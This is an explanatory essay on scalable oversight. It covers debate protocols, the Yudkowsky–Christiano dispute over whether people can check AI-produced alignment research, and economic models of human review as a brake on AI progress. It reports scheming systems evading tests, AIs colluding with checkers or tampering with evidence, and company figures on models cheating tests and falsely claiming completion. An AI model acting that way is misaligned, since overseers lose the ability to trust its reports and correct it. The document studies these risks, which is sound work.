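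The proof covers every problem that such a computation can decide in T steps. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the number of human judgments is O(1), so it stays constant however long the computation is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This version uses cross-examination, in which each debater can question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate. The debaters must also accurately predict what people would say at each step.

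A further theorem allows for people who disagree. Suppose an AI prover is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and claims that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The number of judgments grows with K², where K measures how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. If K doesn't depend on T, the number is again constant. However, with the figures in the published protocol, it is about 20 million even when K = 1. The theorem therefore describes how human effort grows, but a practical version would need a far smaller constant.

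Doubly-efficient debate addresses a throughput limit. If a person could verify the work by reading the whole record, given enough time, debate lets her read only one step. It doesn't help with a competence limit, because a system may reach an answer in a way that has no record people could follow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave that case open.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) regard writing out the whole argument as a significant sacrifice. A system that wrote software would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Their protocol returns to short debates that narrow to one point, but it no longer requires the critic to find the flaw.

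An estimator first gives the probability that the prover's claim is true, and the prover's chance of a small opening reward is the probability that this estimate assigns to its answer. In each round, the prover breaks its current claim into q sub-claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. After d rounds, a human judges the last small question. Apart from the opening reward, the prover gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and gains more for larger errors.

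Suppose the prover hides one false sub-claim among ten without knowing which it is. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same within that sub-claim, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Beyond the opening reward, the prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate.

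The main theorem depends on a number ρ that measures how stable an argument is. If each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the probability that the answer to the whole claim changes must be at most ρε. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Reversing the verdict would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, a single error can change the answer, so ρ = 100.

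The theorem gives a guarantee for each side:

- An honest prover that can break its claim down stably, and can answer every sub-claim, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

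A prover with only an unstable argument loses even if its claim is true. This means rejecting some correct answers, which is safer than accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software and use debate for looser kinds of evidence.

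The guarantees have other limits. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each claim has to break into only a few pieces. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide one. The procedure in the proof would need to know the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator instead. The result also holds on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

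*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. The critic can win at once by showing that the result is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. The critic doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

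Suppose the prover falsely claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. In fact at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are listed wrongly, and checking one of the 66 at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the prover lists only 50, one error would reverse the result, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

A prover that makes a false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 300 debates would catch the prover more than 99 per cent of the time. If each claim split into 99 sub-claims at each of the three levels, checking every branch would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee holds for each individual question. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas in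 the 2025 protocol the estimator's winning strategy depended on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. The critic and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ answers to questions about human judgement. A critic that can predict what people would say could supply most of these answers itself and bring only a flawed sub-claim to the judge, but this doesn't reduce the total number needed. If all the sub-claims have to be true, ρ is as large as the number of sub-claims at each level, and the protocol saves essentially nothing over checking everything.

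The critic may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover to computations that query a black box. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong, or if the black box has a simple algebraic structure. Human judgement is unlikely to have that structure, so the single prover would also need an argument that holds up when a small fraction of human judgements are wrong.

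### Judges who make mistakes

Random mistakes by judges are fairly easy to deal with. If three judges each err independently 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, because adding judges with the same misconception doesn't help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can still work if human judgement is wrong on some set of questions. A dishonest debater would have good reason to steer the argument towards those questions.

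*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human mistakes in carrying out checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Users must supply both rates for each application, and they have to measure the rate of human mistakes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it. A debate could therefore end in the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways that no theorem about correct verdicts covers.

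### How much work is left for people

In the best case, debate reduces the human work on each claim to one small judgment, however long the full argument is. This requires that the claim break down into small pieces that people can judge reliably. Even then, checking a million claims a day at one minute each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

The proposals therefore save human time in other ways. Irving and colleagues suggest training AI models to predict the judges' verdicts, so that people would judge only a minority of debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would use human judgments only during training. Once the system was in use, debates would continue without people, and the prover's output would stand unless the critic found a flaw. With this delegated checking, outputs would not have to wait for a human reviewer, but people would be relying on the critic to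 work as well on new questions as it did in training.

A system would still lose some debates in which it was right, because its answer might rest only on a fragile chain of reasoning or on experience that it could not turn into steps a person could judge.

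## The dispute over whether people could check an AI's alignment research

Many people who hope for a slow takeoff want early AI systems to do much of the alignment research that later, more dangerous systems will require. Someone then has to judge whether that research is good enough to rely on. If no one can, a slow takeoff loses much of its safety advantage, because the extra years of AI labour produce work that no one can safely use.

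Carlsmith bases his case for the plan on the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. An alignment MVP is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could solve the whole alignment problem alone, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would then help them solve the rest much faster. With that help, they might succeed even if they could never have done so alone. Carlsmith fears that AI will speed up AI development while safety work is still limited by "slow, scarce humans".

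*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes two ways the plan could fail. Researchers might find no solution and know it, or they might produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody has noticed. In the first case, they have a reason to hold back the next system, and checking becomes a bottleneck. In the second, the work passes review on schedule and the company deploys a dangerous system.

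### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects people to miss the errors. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone, he argues that somebody will need to use AI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already do this themselves, the AI's plan must draw on facts about the world that they don't know, so they won't be able to work out all the plan's results. He concludes that if an AI output could save the world, people could not check it before using it.

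People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. Anyone with a computer can confirm the factors of the 250-digit number RSA-250 by multiplying them, though nobody could have found them by hand. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on another point in the list, that a plan has its effects in the real world, which nobody fully understands. No simple calculation can confirm that carrying out a plan won't have terrible results. Alignment research falls somewhere between these cases. People can study a paper or a program for as long as they like before acting on it, but its most important claim may be a prediction about a system that doesn't exist yet.

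In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky applied his argument to alignment research directly. If people vote an AI's proposals up or down, he said, training will teach the AI to exploit whatever persuades them. Experimenters have since observed this effect on a small scale. The MIRI list adds that raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their approval perfectly will also learn their errors. Yudkowsky had watched other people fall for arguments that didn't fool him, and he inferred that a clever enough AI would find arguments that fooled him too.

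Yudkowsky offered an example from his own work on decision theory, the study of rational choice. He claimed that before he published it, someone who knew the theory could have used it to hide a trap in an alignment proposal, and no other expert would have known to look for it. Patel reasonably replied that he couldn't evaluate this claim, which put him in the position Yudkowsky was warning about.

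Patel then asked whether people could demand a mathematical proof that an alignment method works. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could state the right theorem would already have solved almost the whole problem. If the AI chose the theorem as well as proving it, people would have to trust its informal explanation of what the theorem meant. For example, software could confirm a proof that a system will never take any action on a list of harmful actions, but the proof wouldn't show that the list is complete.

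Testing has a similar gap. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that proposes an alignment method and predicts how a system trained with it will behave while still too weak to hurt anyone. Every prediction comes true. The developers then make the system powerful enough that their safety depends on the method, and the system kills them. He compared the early tests to a toy model that a seller shows an investor before asking for all his money. The investor can check the toy model, but he has to take the seller's word that the real strategy works the same way. According to the MIRI list, one reason a more powerful AI might behave differently is that pretending to be aligned is a problem that appears only in fairly capable systems, so tests on weaker ones may not reveal it.

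Patel objected that in most domains verifying an answer is easier than generating one. Yudkowsky agreed, because people can usually try something and see if it works, or they understand what makes an answer good and can check it against a list of criteria. He thought neither applied to aligning a superintelligence, because a failed trial could kill everyone and people don't know the criteria. Patel suggested that AI could help write the criteria, but recognised that people would then have to judge whether those criteria were right.

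This exchange gives a test for any piece of alignment research, which is whether people could try it safely and whether they know what a good answer looks like. The test is more useful than the general claim that checking is easier, and some research passes it. Yudkowsky himself said people can verify results in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, and suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for it.

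Yudkowsky thought people had a poor record on the rest. He said people had argued for about ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest and human. Patel suspected that concrete proposals, written almost as code, would be easier to compare. They probably would be, since researchers could try them on existing systems and discard the ones that failed. But Yudkowsky also had a point when he replied that reading the code would not reveal what the system would do once it became dangerously intelligent.

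### The case that checking is easier

Christiano responded to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that the claim conflicts with practical experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

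When a reader asked for examples, Christiano listed several kinds of work that are easier to evaluate than to produce. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to confirm that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to invent it. It is also far easier to tell whether a quantum computer works by running experiments on it than to build one. Christiano believed the same was true of philosophy and alignment ideas, although he said the evidence there was less objective.

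Some of these examples support Christiano better than others. Physicists can compare a theory with measurements, and a quantum computer that doesn't work will fail in testing without hurting anyone, so both examples meet the conditions Yudkowsky had named. Christiano had the least evidence for the examples closest to the disputed part of alignment research.

Leike has likewise argued that evaluation is easier than generation, and that people can therefore supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has pointed out that people can confirm an outcome without understanding the method behind it. For example, researchers could challenge an AI to change a file on a sealed test computer. If the file changes, they know the seal has failed, even if none of them understands how the AI got through.

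Shulman's point applies to a substantial part of safety work, because finding holes in safeguards is one of the main things researchers would want AI systems to do. It helps much less with checking a claim that a safeguard has no holes. An unchanged file could mean that the seal is sound, that the AI wasn't clever enough to break it, or that the AI chose not to.

Christiano agreed that a deceptive supplier could build a chip that experts would mistake for useful AI hardware, but thought this would be much harder than building a chip that worked. He also thought that recognising another person's correct explanation of why the chip was useless would be easier than designing the fake. His approach to alignment uses the same idea, in that developers would train AI systems, as in debate, to find compelling objections to one another's proposals.

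Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to cooperate against the people using them. The MIRI list describes a designer AI that commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its dangerous design through. Christiano replied that developers wouldn't have to rely on the checker's incentives, because they could keep training systems until they had one that raised compelling objections. This reply works only if people can tell a compelling objection from an empty one. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran show how that can fail, since an honest critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to point to a particular flaw.

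The two men disagree most about what people can learn in advance. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right the first time they run a system that could kill everyone, but he thinks they can learn from failures before then. For instance, they can study weaker systems that behave well only to deceive their developers. Never solving that problem would kill them, but solving it would let them study the problems that the deception was hiding.

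Christiano also concedes that people won't be able to check some things, though he expects AI systems to do a great deal of useful, checkable work first. People usually settle disputes about methods by seeing what works, but he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He therefore expects some of the highest-level questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he adds that an AI might tamper with the evidence people see, using facts about the world so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering however long they looked.

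### Easier does not mean easy

After making the halting problem argument described earlier, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, he wrote, people can delegate almost anything, and delegating alignment research to AI makes complete sense. But he doubts that people can check even the goods in their own homes. He believes that if he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He has often had a sore neck after sitting at a desk, and only then realized that he had been holding his head at an awkward angle to see the screen.

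He and Christiano had once argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are a bad product. These machines blow hot air out through a window, which draws warm air into the building from outside. Anyone can buy one and measure the room's temperature, yet the two researchers still disagreed.

Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed Christiano's claim. Christiano had said that checking is easier than generation, but a sore neck shows only that checking a desk isn't easy. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable, even though few could build one. On this view, a hidden fault counts against Christiano's claim only if making a better chair from scratch would be easier than noticing the fault.

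The readers were right about what Christiano had said, but Wentworth's answer shows why Christiano's point may not be enough. If there is just one property of an AI system that people need for their survival and can't verify, they can't safely delegate the alignment of that system, even if most of its properties are easy to verify.

Checking a safety argument could be much easier than producing it and still delay a release. Suppose that producing a sound argument takes 1,000 years of expert work and checking it takes 100. A team of 50 experts would still need two years to check it, and a company that wanted to release its system sooner would have to wait or skip the check. This is a throughput limit, which more experts or AI assistants could relieve. If checking required an insight that none of the experts had, the tenfold difference in work would not help.

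### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, compares the people who would use an AI alignment researcher to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know that this is impossible, and the expert can't make her understand. Wentworth argues that when clients hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves, their own ignorance is usually the main obstacle, and a better expert doesn't remove it. They may not even manage to hire a real expert, because they can't tell one from a confident fraud, and they can't improve the work by trial and error if they don't notice that it is bad.

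In his example for AI, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces the sort of text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. Wentworth expects many people to see through this mistake, but thinks real ones will be subtler.

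One reader, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this argument proves too much, since no single person could design an iPhone or a Boeing aircraft, yet both work. Wentworth answered that successful clients could often have done each part themselves, or were buying a standard product that other experts knew how to judge. His uncle, who runs a septic business, had paid for a custom app to keep track of his customers that was slow and full of bugs.

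Another reader, writing as DirectedEvolution, gave a more convincing account of when delegation works. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing any rocket science, because anybody could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. Louis XV was rich too, but he couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because doctors in his time had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked. By the same reasoning, if nobody can verify a solution to the alignment problem, people have no more reason to trust a human's solution than an AI's.

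The smallpox example also shows that a competence limit can be temporary. Once researchers had invented the clinical trial, officials who couldn't have designed a vaccine could find out whether one worked. Alignment researchers might likewise invent tests that let people judge work they could not have done. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to AI to first learn as much as they can about aligning systems smarter than themselves, because even partial understanding would help them catch more errors. A slow takeoff would give them more time to learn.

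### Experiments, proofs and arguments

How much alignment research people could check depends on what the research consists of. Carlsmith sorts research by the methods available for evaluating it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear numerical measure has improved.
- In "normal science", people can test predictions by experiment or check the mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", they can rely on neither experiments nor formal methods, and mostly have to think about it.

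How much imagination a discovery took does not affect whether Carlsmith classes it as conceptual research. He excludes relativity, despite it being a huge conceptual breakthrough, because other people could test Einstein's predictions and check his mathematics. Carlsmith includes philosophy and futurism, fields in which he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking it. If an AI agent reports that a new training method makes models lie less often, people can run the experiment again. Sometimes they can measure progress with one number, as Anthropic did for its automated alignment researchers.

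But experiments that seem routine contain many small judgements. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of automated red teaming, in which AI agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The agents have to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and how to interpret what the model does. An agent might also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it was being tested.

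Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong, well-established methods for checking it. These methods work for formal results in alignment research until someone applies a theorem to a real AI system. Yudkowsky worried about whether the theorem's assumptions are true of that system and whether its conclusion amounts to safety. Experiments may settle some of these questions, but the rest are conceptual.

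Safety assessments also depend on conceptual judgements, even if experiments supply most of the evidence. Developers can't test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge how much these reveal about its behaviour when the stakes are real. Researchers who try to make AI more capable rarely have this problem, because they can usually measure what they want directly.

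Combining sound results can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a safety assessment relies on three tests, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if they all rely on the system being unable to tell when it is being tested, and it can tell, they will fail together, and the chance could be as high as one in ten. Someone has to judge how closely the tests are related. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that this will be harder when AI agents do the research, because they share training data and internal parameters and can produce far more studies for people to compare.

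In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, given at Anthropic in 2025, Carlsmith describes a "one-two punch" that starts with the work people can check. AI systems would first do a huge amount of experimental research, much of it on supervising AI, detecting scheming and predicting how systems will behave on new tasks. People would then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research.

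Testing supervision methods by experiment is the most promising way to let people check an AI's alignment research, because it could do for alignment what the clinical trial did for medicine. But researchers can measure how well a method works only on questions whose answers they can find some other way. Before they rely on it for conceptual questions, they have to decide that it will work equally well on them. Many experiments could make that decision much better informed, but it would still depend partly on judgement.

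The same classification suggests that human checking would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that capabilities research involves a lot of "number-go-up" work, while some alignment research is conceptual. If people insisted on checking everything properly, they could therefore approve a more powerful system before they could approve the argument that it is safe. This would slow AI progress as a whole only if developers held back each new system until its safety argument was approved.

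### Whether each generation could check the next

The plan described earlier, in which each generation of AI agents helps build the safety case for the next, would spare people from judging a superintelligence's research with today's tools. The hope is that each generation will be able to do the research needed to align the next, if the next is only slightly more capable.

Christiano expects AI progress to allow this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks developers don't need to leap suddenly from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training the systems as their intelligence gradually increases. Yudkowsky told Patel that he expected AI to stay near human ability for somewhat longer than he once had. But he shrugged when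 asked how long, and said people were learning about AI systems far more slowly than the systems were improving.

Time and AI assistants would both ease the throughput limit. AI assistants could repeat experiments, look for bugs and identify the few points on which a result depends. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts, and a takeoff lasting years would give it time to train more.

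The assistants help with the competence limit only if people can trust their verdicts. Suppose people can assess the first generation themselves, and each later assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a scheming system. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through ten assessments without an error is about 60 per cent. It is also about 60 per cent for twenty smaller steps with a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each, so a more gradual takeoff makes the chain safer only if halving the size of each step cuts its risk of error by more than half. A single mistake could also be hard to correct, because the scheming system would then help to assess its successor.

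Even a system that isn't scheming may check research poorly, because if people trained it on their own flawed judgements, it may honestly repeat their errors. For this reason, when the next system will itself do alignment research, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* requires each safety assessment to estimate both how likely that system is to be free of scheming and how likely people are to be able to evaluate its research well enough for the following assessment. The second estimate should become harder over time. At first, people would choose the research questions and write the safety assessment themselves. Later, AI agents would write the assessments, perhaps using unfamiliar concepts, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

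The paper's figures from AI companies suggest that present systems don't reliably report failure. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. People could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they usually won't know about an open research problem.

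People don't have to trust a stronger system if it can turn its findings into something they can check, such as a proof, a repeatable experiment or a working attack. The chain is much safer where that is possible. For judgements that can't be checked this way, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes two options. Developers can train agents on similar tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over, or they can use scalable oversight, such as debate, to break the judgement into parts that people can assess. Neither is ready, and the paper cites Leike for the view that researchers have made minimal progress in training AI to do hard-to-check tasks well.

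In a fast takeoff, people might not notice when they could no longer verify an AI's alignment research. In a slower one they would have more chances to notice, provided that some of the failures were visible. AI systems could help expose failures even if nobody trusted their solutions. Carlsmith expects automated research to be useful for producing evidence of danger, and when an AI demonstrates that a safety method fails, people can often confirm the failure themselves. They could then hold back the next system until they had a method that passed.

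## Economic models of human review as a limit on AI progress

Suppose people spend 90 days producing a research project and 10 days reviewing it. If AI does the production 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days, but the review still takes 10. The whole project then takes 10.9 days instead of 100, which is about 9.2 times faster.

In general, if human review takes a share s of the original time and everything else becomes k times faster, the speed-up is:

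1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 10 per cent, the speed-up cannot exceed 10. Making AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. The part of a program that cannot be split among processors limits the gain from adding more.

The same ceiling applies to the number of projects people can finish. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on review and AI takes over the rest, they can review full time and finish ten times as many projects. To go further, they need more reviewers or less review per project.

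The table gives the speed-up for several review shares.

| Share of original time spent on review | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Cutting the review share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent less than doubles the speed-up when AI is 10 times faster, but raises it about ninefold when AI is 1,000 times faster. The share might fall because people skip some checks, read faster with AI help, or leave checks to machines. It might also rise if AI's work takes people longer to review than a colleague's. If it took twice as long, the 100-day project would take 20.9 days, a speed-up of only 4.8 times.

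### Whether human effort grows with the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to expect that people will always have to put in some effort. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the AI system can't guess what the person wants, so she has to tell it. She also has to verify the results, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that the system can handle. Her total effort, H, is:

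H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here c_v, c_c and c_d are the average effort she spends per decision on verifying, correcting and dividing. Her total effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI system reduces the numbers in the brackets, but this remains true unless all four fall to zero.

In one of Liang's simulations, a system that could infer nothing about what people wanted needed 1.05 units of human effort per decision. A system that could infer 99 per cent of it needed 0.06 units, of which 0.05 went on verification. As AI systems get better at understanding what people want, checking could therefore become most of the remaining human work. But Liang chose the 0.05 as an input, so the simulation is not evidence of how much checking people do in practice.

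Liang describes the main result as "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from assuming that each kind of effort grows with the task. For verification, Liang assumes that people must inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output. Liang accepts that automated tests and formal proofs could break this assumption, so a larger task would need hardly any more human checking. People would still have to specify what they wanted.

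Liang's argument about reliability is less convincing. If each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only about 37 per cent. A person who wants at least an 80 per cent chance that each stretch of work is free of errors has to check every 22 steps. Liang suggests that checks will become rarer only slowly, because each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about the same engineering effort. At 99.9 per cent, however, the checker has to check only every 223 steps. If each nine takes the same effort, each round of that effort makes checks about ten times rarer. Human effort would still be proportional to the length of the task, as Liang claims, but the proportion could soon be tiny.

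### Checking a sample

People can also reduce the review share by checking a random sample of outputs. If one output in 1,000 is bad, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen outputs are all good is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. Someone who checks 3,000 outputs and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad.

She needs about 3,000 checks whether the system has produced a million outputs or a billion. At ten minutes each, they would take her 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the outputs are separate and she only wants to know how often they are bad, the fraction she has to inspect can therefore shrink towards zero as the volume grows, rather than staying fixed as Liang assumes.

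However, checking a sample measures the failure rate without removing most of the failures. If 1,000 of a million outputs are bad, 3,000 random checks will find about three of them, and the rest will go into use. An online shop could accept that for product descriptions, because customers would report mistakes and the shop could correct them.

Random sampling gives almost no protection against a single disaster. If one of a million outputs would cause a catastrophe, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 95 per cent chance, people would have to check 950,000. They can do better by concentrating on the outputs that could do the most harm, but only if they can identify them. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to turn to this kind of triage as AI work outgrows the supply of experts.

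All these figures assume that the checker recognises every bad output she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she will miss every bad output in 3,000 checks about 22 per cent of the time, and she needs about 6,000 checks to reduce that to 5 per cent. If she can't recognise any, no sample is large enough. Spot checks can therefore help when there are too many outputs to review, but not when reviewers can't tell which ones are bad.

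### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

The review share also depends on how much firms will pay for review. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage. The firm can afford to verify the result when a check costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay for assurance about that task.

The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

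cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result was right. It can be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for an investment in a new company. A longer feedback time raises the cost of review because the person who approves the result is responsible for it until the outcome is known, even if she spent only an hour reading it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell early whether the result will prove right.

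Expert checking can still be expensive if pay rises faster than experience. Suppose an expert has four times a colleague's experience and eight times the pay. She checks an output in a quarter of the time, so each of her checks costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 40 are in both groups. The gap is 20 percentage points, but 30 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone" and identify them as the real source of danger.

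A firm may well automate those 30 tasks anyway. Suppose a $1 million check would prevent an expected $5 million of harm, but the firm would bear only 10 per cent of that harm. The check would save the firm $500,000, less than it costs, so the firm skips it and society is $4 million worse off. If the law made the firm bear 30 per cent of the harm, the check would save it $1.5 million and the firm would buy it. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert verifiers in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where failure is costly to the firm itself.

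In the $5 million example, verification doesn't slow anything down, because the firm goes ahead without it. Catalini and colleagues also consider a rule that would make firms wait. Society would set a limit on the harm it was willing to risk, and firms could use only this much AI labour:

permitted AI labour = harm limit / ((1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share))

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely AI systems follow human intentions. The verifiable share is the part of AI's work that people can afford to check. If alignment is 0.9 and the verifiable share is 80 per cent, the limit is divided by 0.02. Verification would be a true bottleneck under this rule, because raising the verifiable share to 90 per cent would halve the divisor to 0.01 and let firms use twice as much AI labour.

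### What keeps verification expensive

Verification stays expensive in this model mainly because Catalini and colleagues assume that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. They accept that the price of AI checks would fall towards zero as computing power grew. But they represent these shared blind spots with a "correlation penalty", which makes AI drift away from human intentions much faster when firms rely on AI checks. They set this penalty far above 1 without measuring it. If AI checkers made mostly different mistakes from the systems they checked, verification could become cheap along with everything else, and the gap could close.

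They count a check as human verification only if machines can't do it. Checks that a machine can carry out, such as running a standard test on a program, count as ordinary production. Human verification is therefore scarce partly by definition, and the important question is how much of it will remain. They expect machines to keep taking over more of it.

Catalini and colleagues claim that verification caps the value people can get from AI, but their core model gives this claim only limited support. In its equations, unverified AI labour adds nothing to productive capacity, even when the work is good. In reality, a program that nobody has read can still process a shop's orders correctly. The verifiable share also doesn't depend on how much work AI does. If it stayed at 40 per cent, the amount of verified AI labour would grow as fast as computing power. Growth can falter in the core model because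 unverified work wastes resources or because people lose the experience they need for checking, but not because reviewers run out of hours. Catalini and colleagues expect this too when they discuss extensions.

The core model is not fitted to data. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and its graphs use illustrative values. The model is useful for explaining why firms might use AI systems that nobody has checked, but it can't predict how soon this would happen or how much it would cost.

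Other economists expect people to matter much less. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually does every task essential for growth, and output rises with computing power. Catalini and colleagues contrast this model with their own and reply that unverified output may not be worth having. The disagreement depends largely on whether machines will be able to verify the output themselves.

### Feedback loops in AI research

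Amdahl's law treats the speed of AI as fixed, so it leaves out the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop could keep accelerating without more people or more computing power.

Their estimate has three steps:

1. Research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling research effort triples efficiency.
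2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.
3. To keep the loop going, those seven points have to triple research effort in turn, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

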